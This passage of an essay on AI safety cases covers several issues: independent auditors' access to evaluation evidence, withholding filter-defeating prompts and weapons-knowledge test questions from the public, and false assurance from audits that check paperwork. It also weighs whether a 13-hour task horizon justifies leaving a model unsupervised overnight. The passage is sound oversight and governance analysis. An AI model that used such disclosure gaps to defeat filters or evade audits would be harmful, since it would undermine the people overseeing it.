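Auditors need a right to see the evidence. The Ministry of Defence assumes that an independent safety auditor will need access to the data behind a safety case. An auditor could inspect METR's private tasks under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the instructions and scoring were fair, although everyone else would still have to trust the auditor's judgement.

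There is less agreement about how much to reveal to the public. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish a system's design, its evaluation methods and its general hazards, but give only trusted people the details that attackers could use, such as the exact prompts that defeat a filter. They argue from the history of open-source software, where openness helped people find and fix flaws faster. The comparison works well for a filter, which a developer can repair in a day, but less well for knowledge about weapons, because nobody can take back what a reader has learned. Even the questions used to test a system's knowledge of weapons may therefore have to stay confidential.

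False assurance is the hardest objection to answer. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns against treating documentation as "a talisman", and the Nimrod review illustrates the danger. Aerossurance's list of the review's criticisms includes safety cases that people wrote to reach the answer they wanted, and audits that examined how a case was produced instead of whether it was right. An auditor could likewise confirm that all nine fields of an evidence record are complete without asking whether a horizon below 13 hours makes it safe to leave the model alone overnight. Hashes and signatures might also make a poor argument more persuasive.

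The ministry also requires contractors to use engineering methods that can find evidence against their own claims, and to rely on several kinds of evidence so that one error does not invalidate the whole argument. For the 13-hour claim, the engineers should list the evidence against it, including the long tasks that Opus 4.6 has already solved, beside METR's estimate.

In Bicakci's design, a signed record proves which model and scoring rules an agency used on a grant application, but not that the resulting score was fair. An auditor of a safety case could likewise sign two separate statements, one that the evidence is what the company relied on and another that it supports the claim. If the record had been complete, an auditor could have signed the first statement for the case of 25 February, but not the second.
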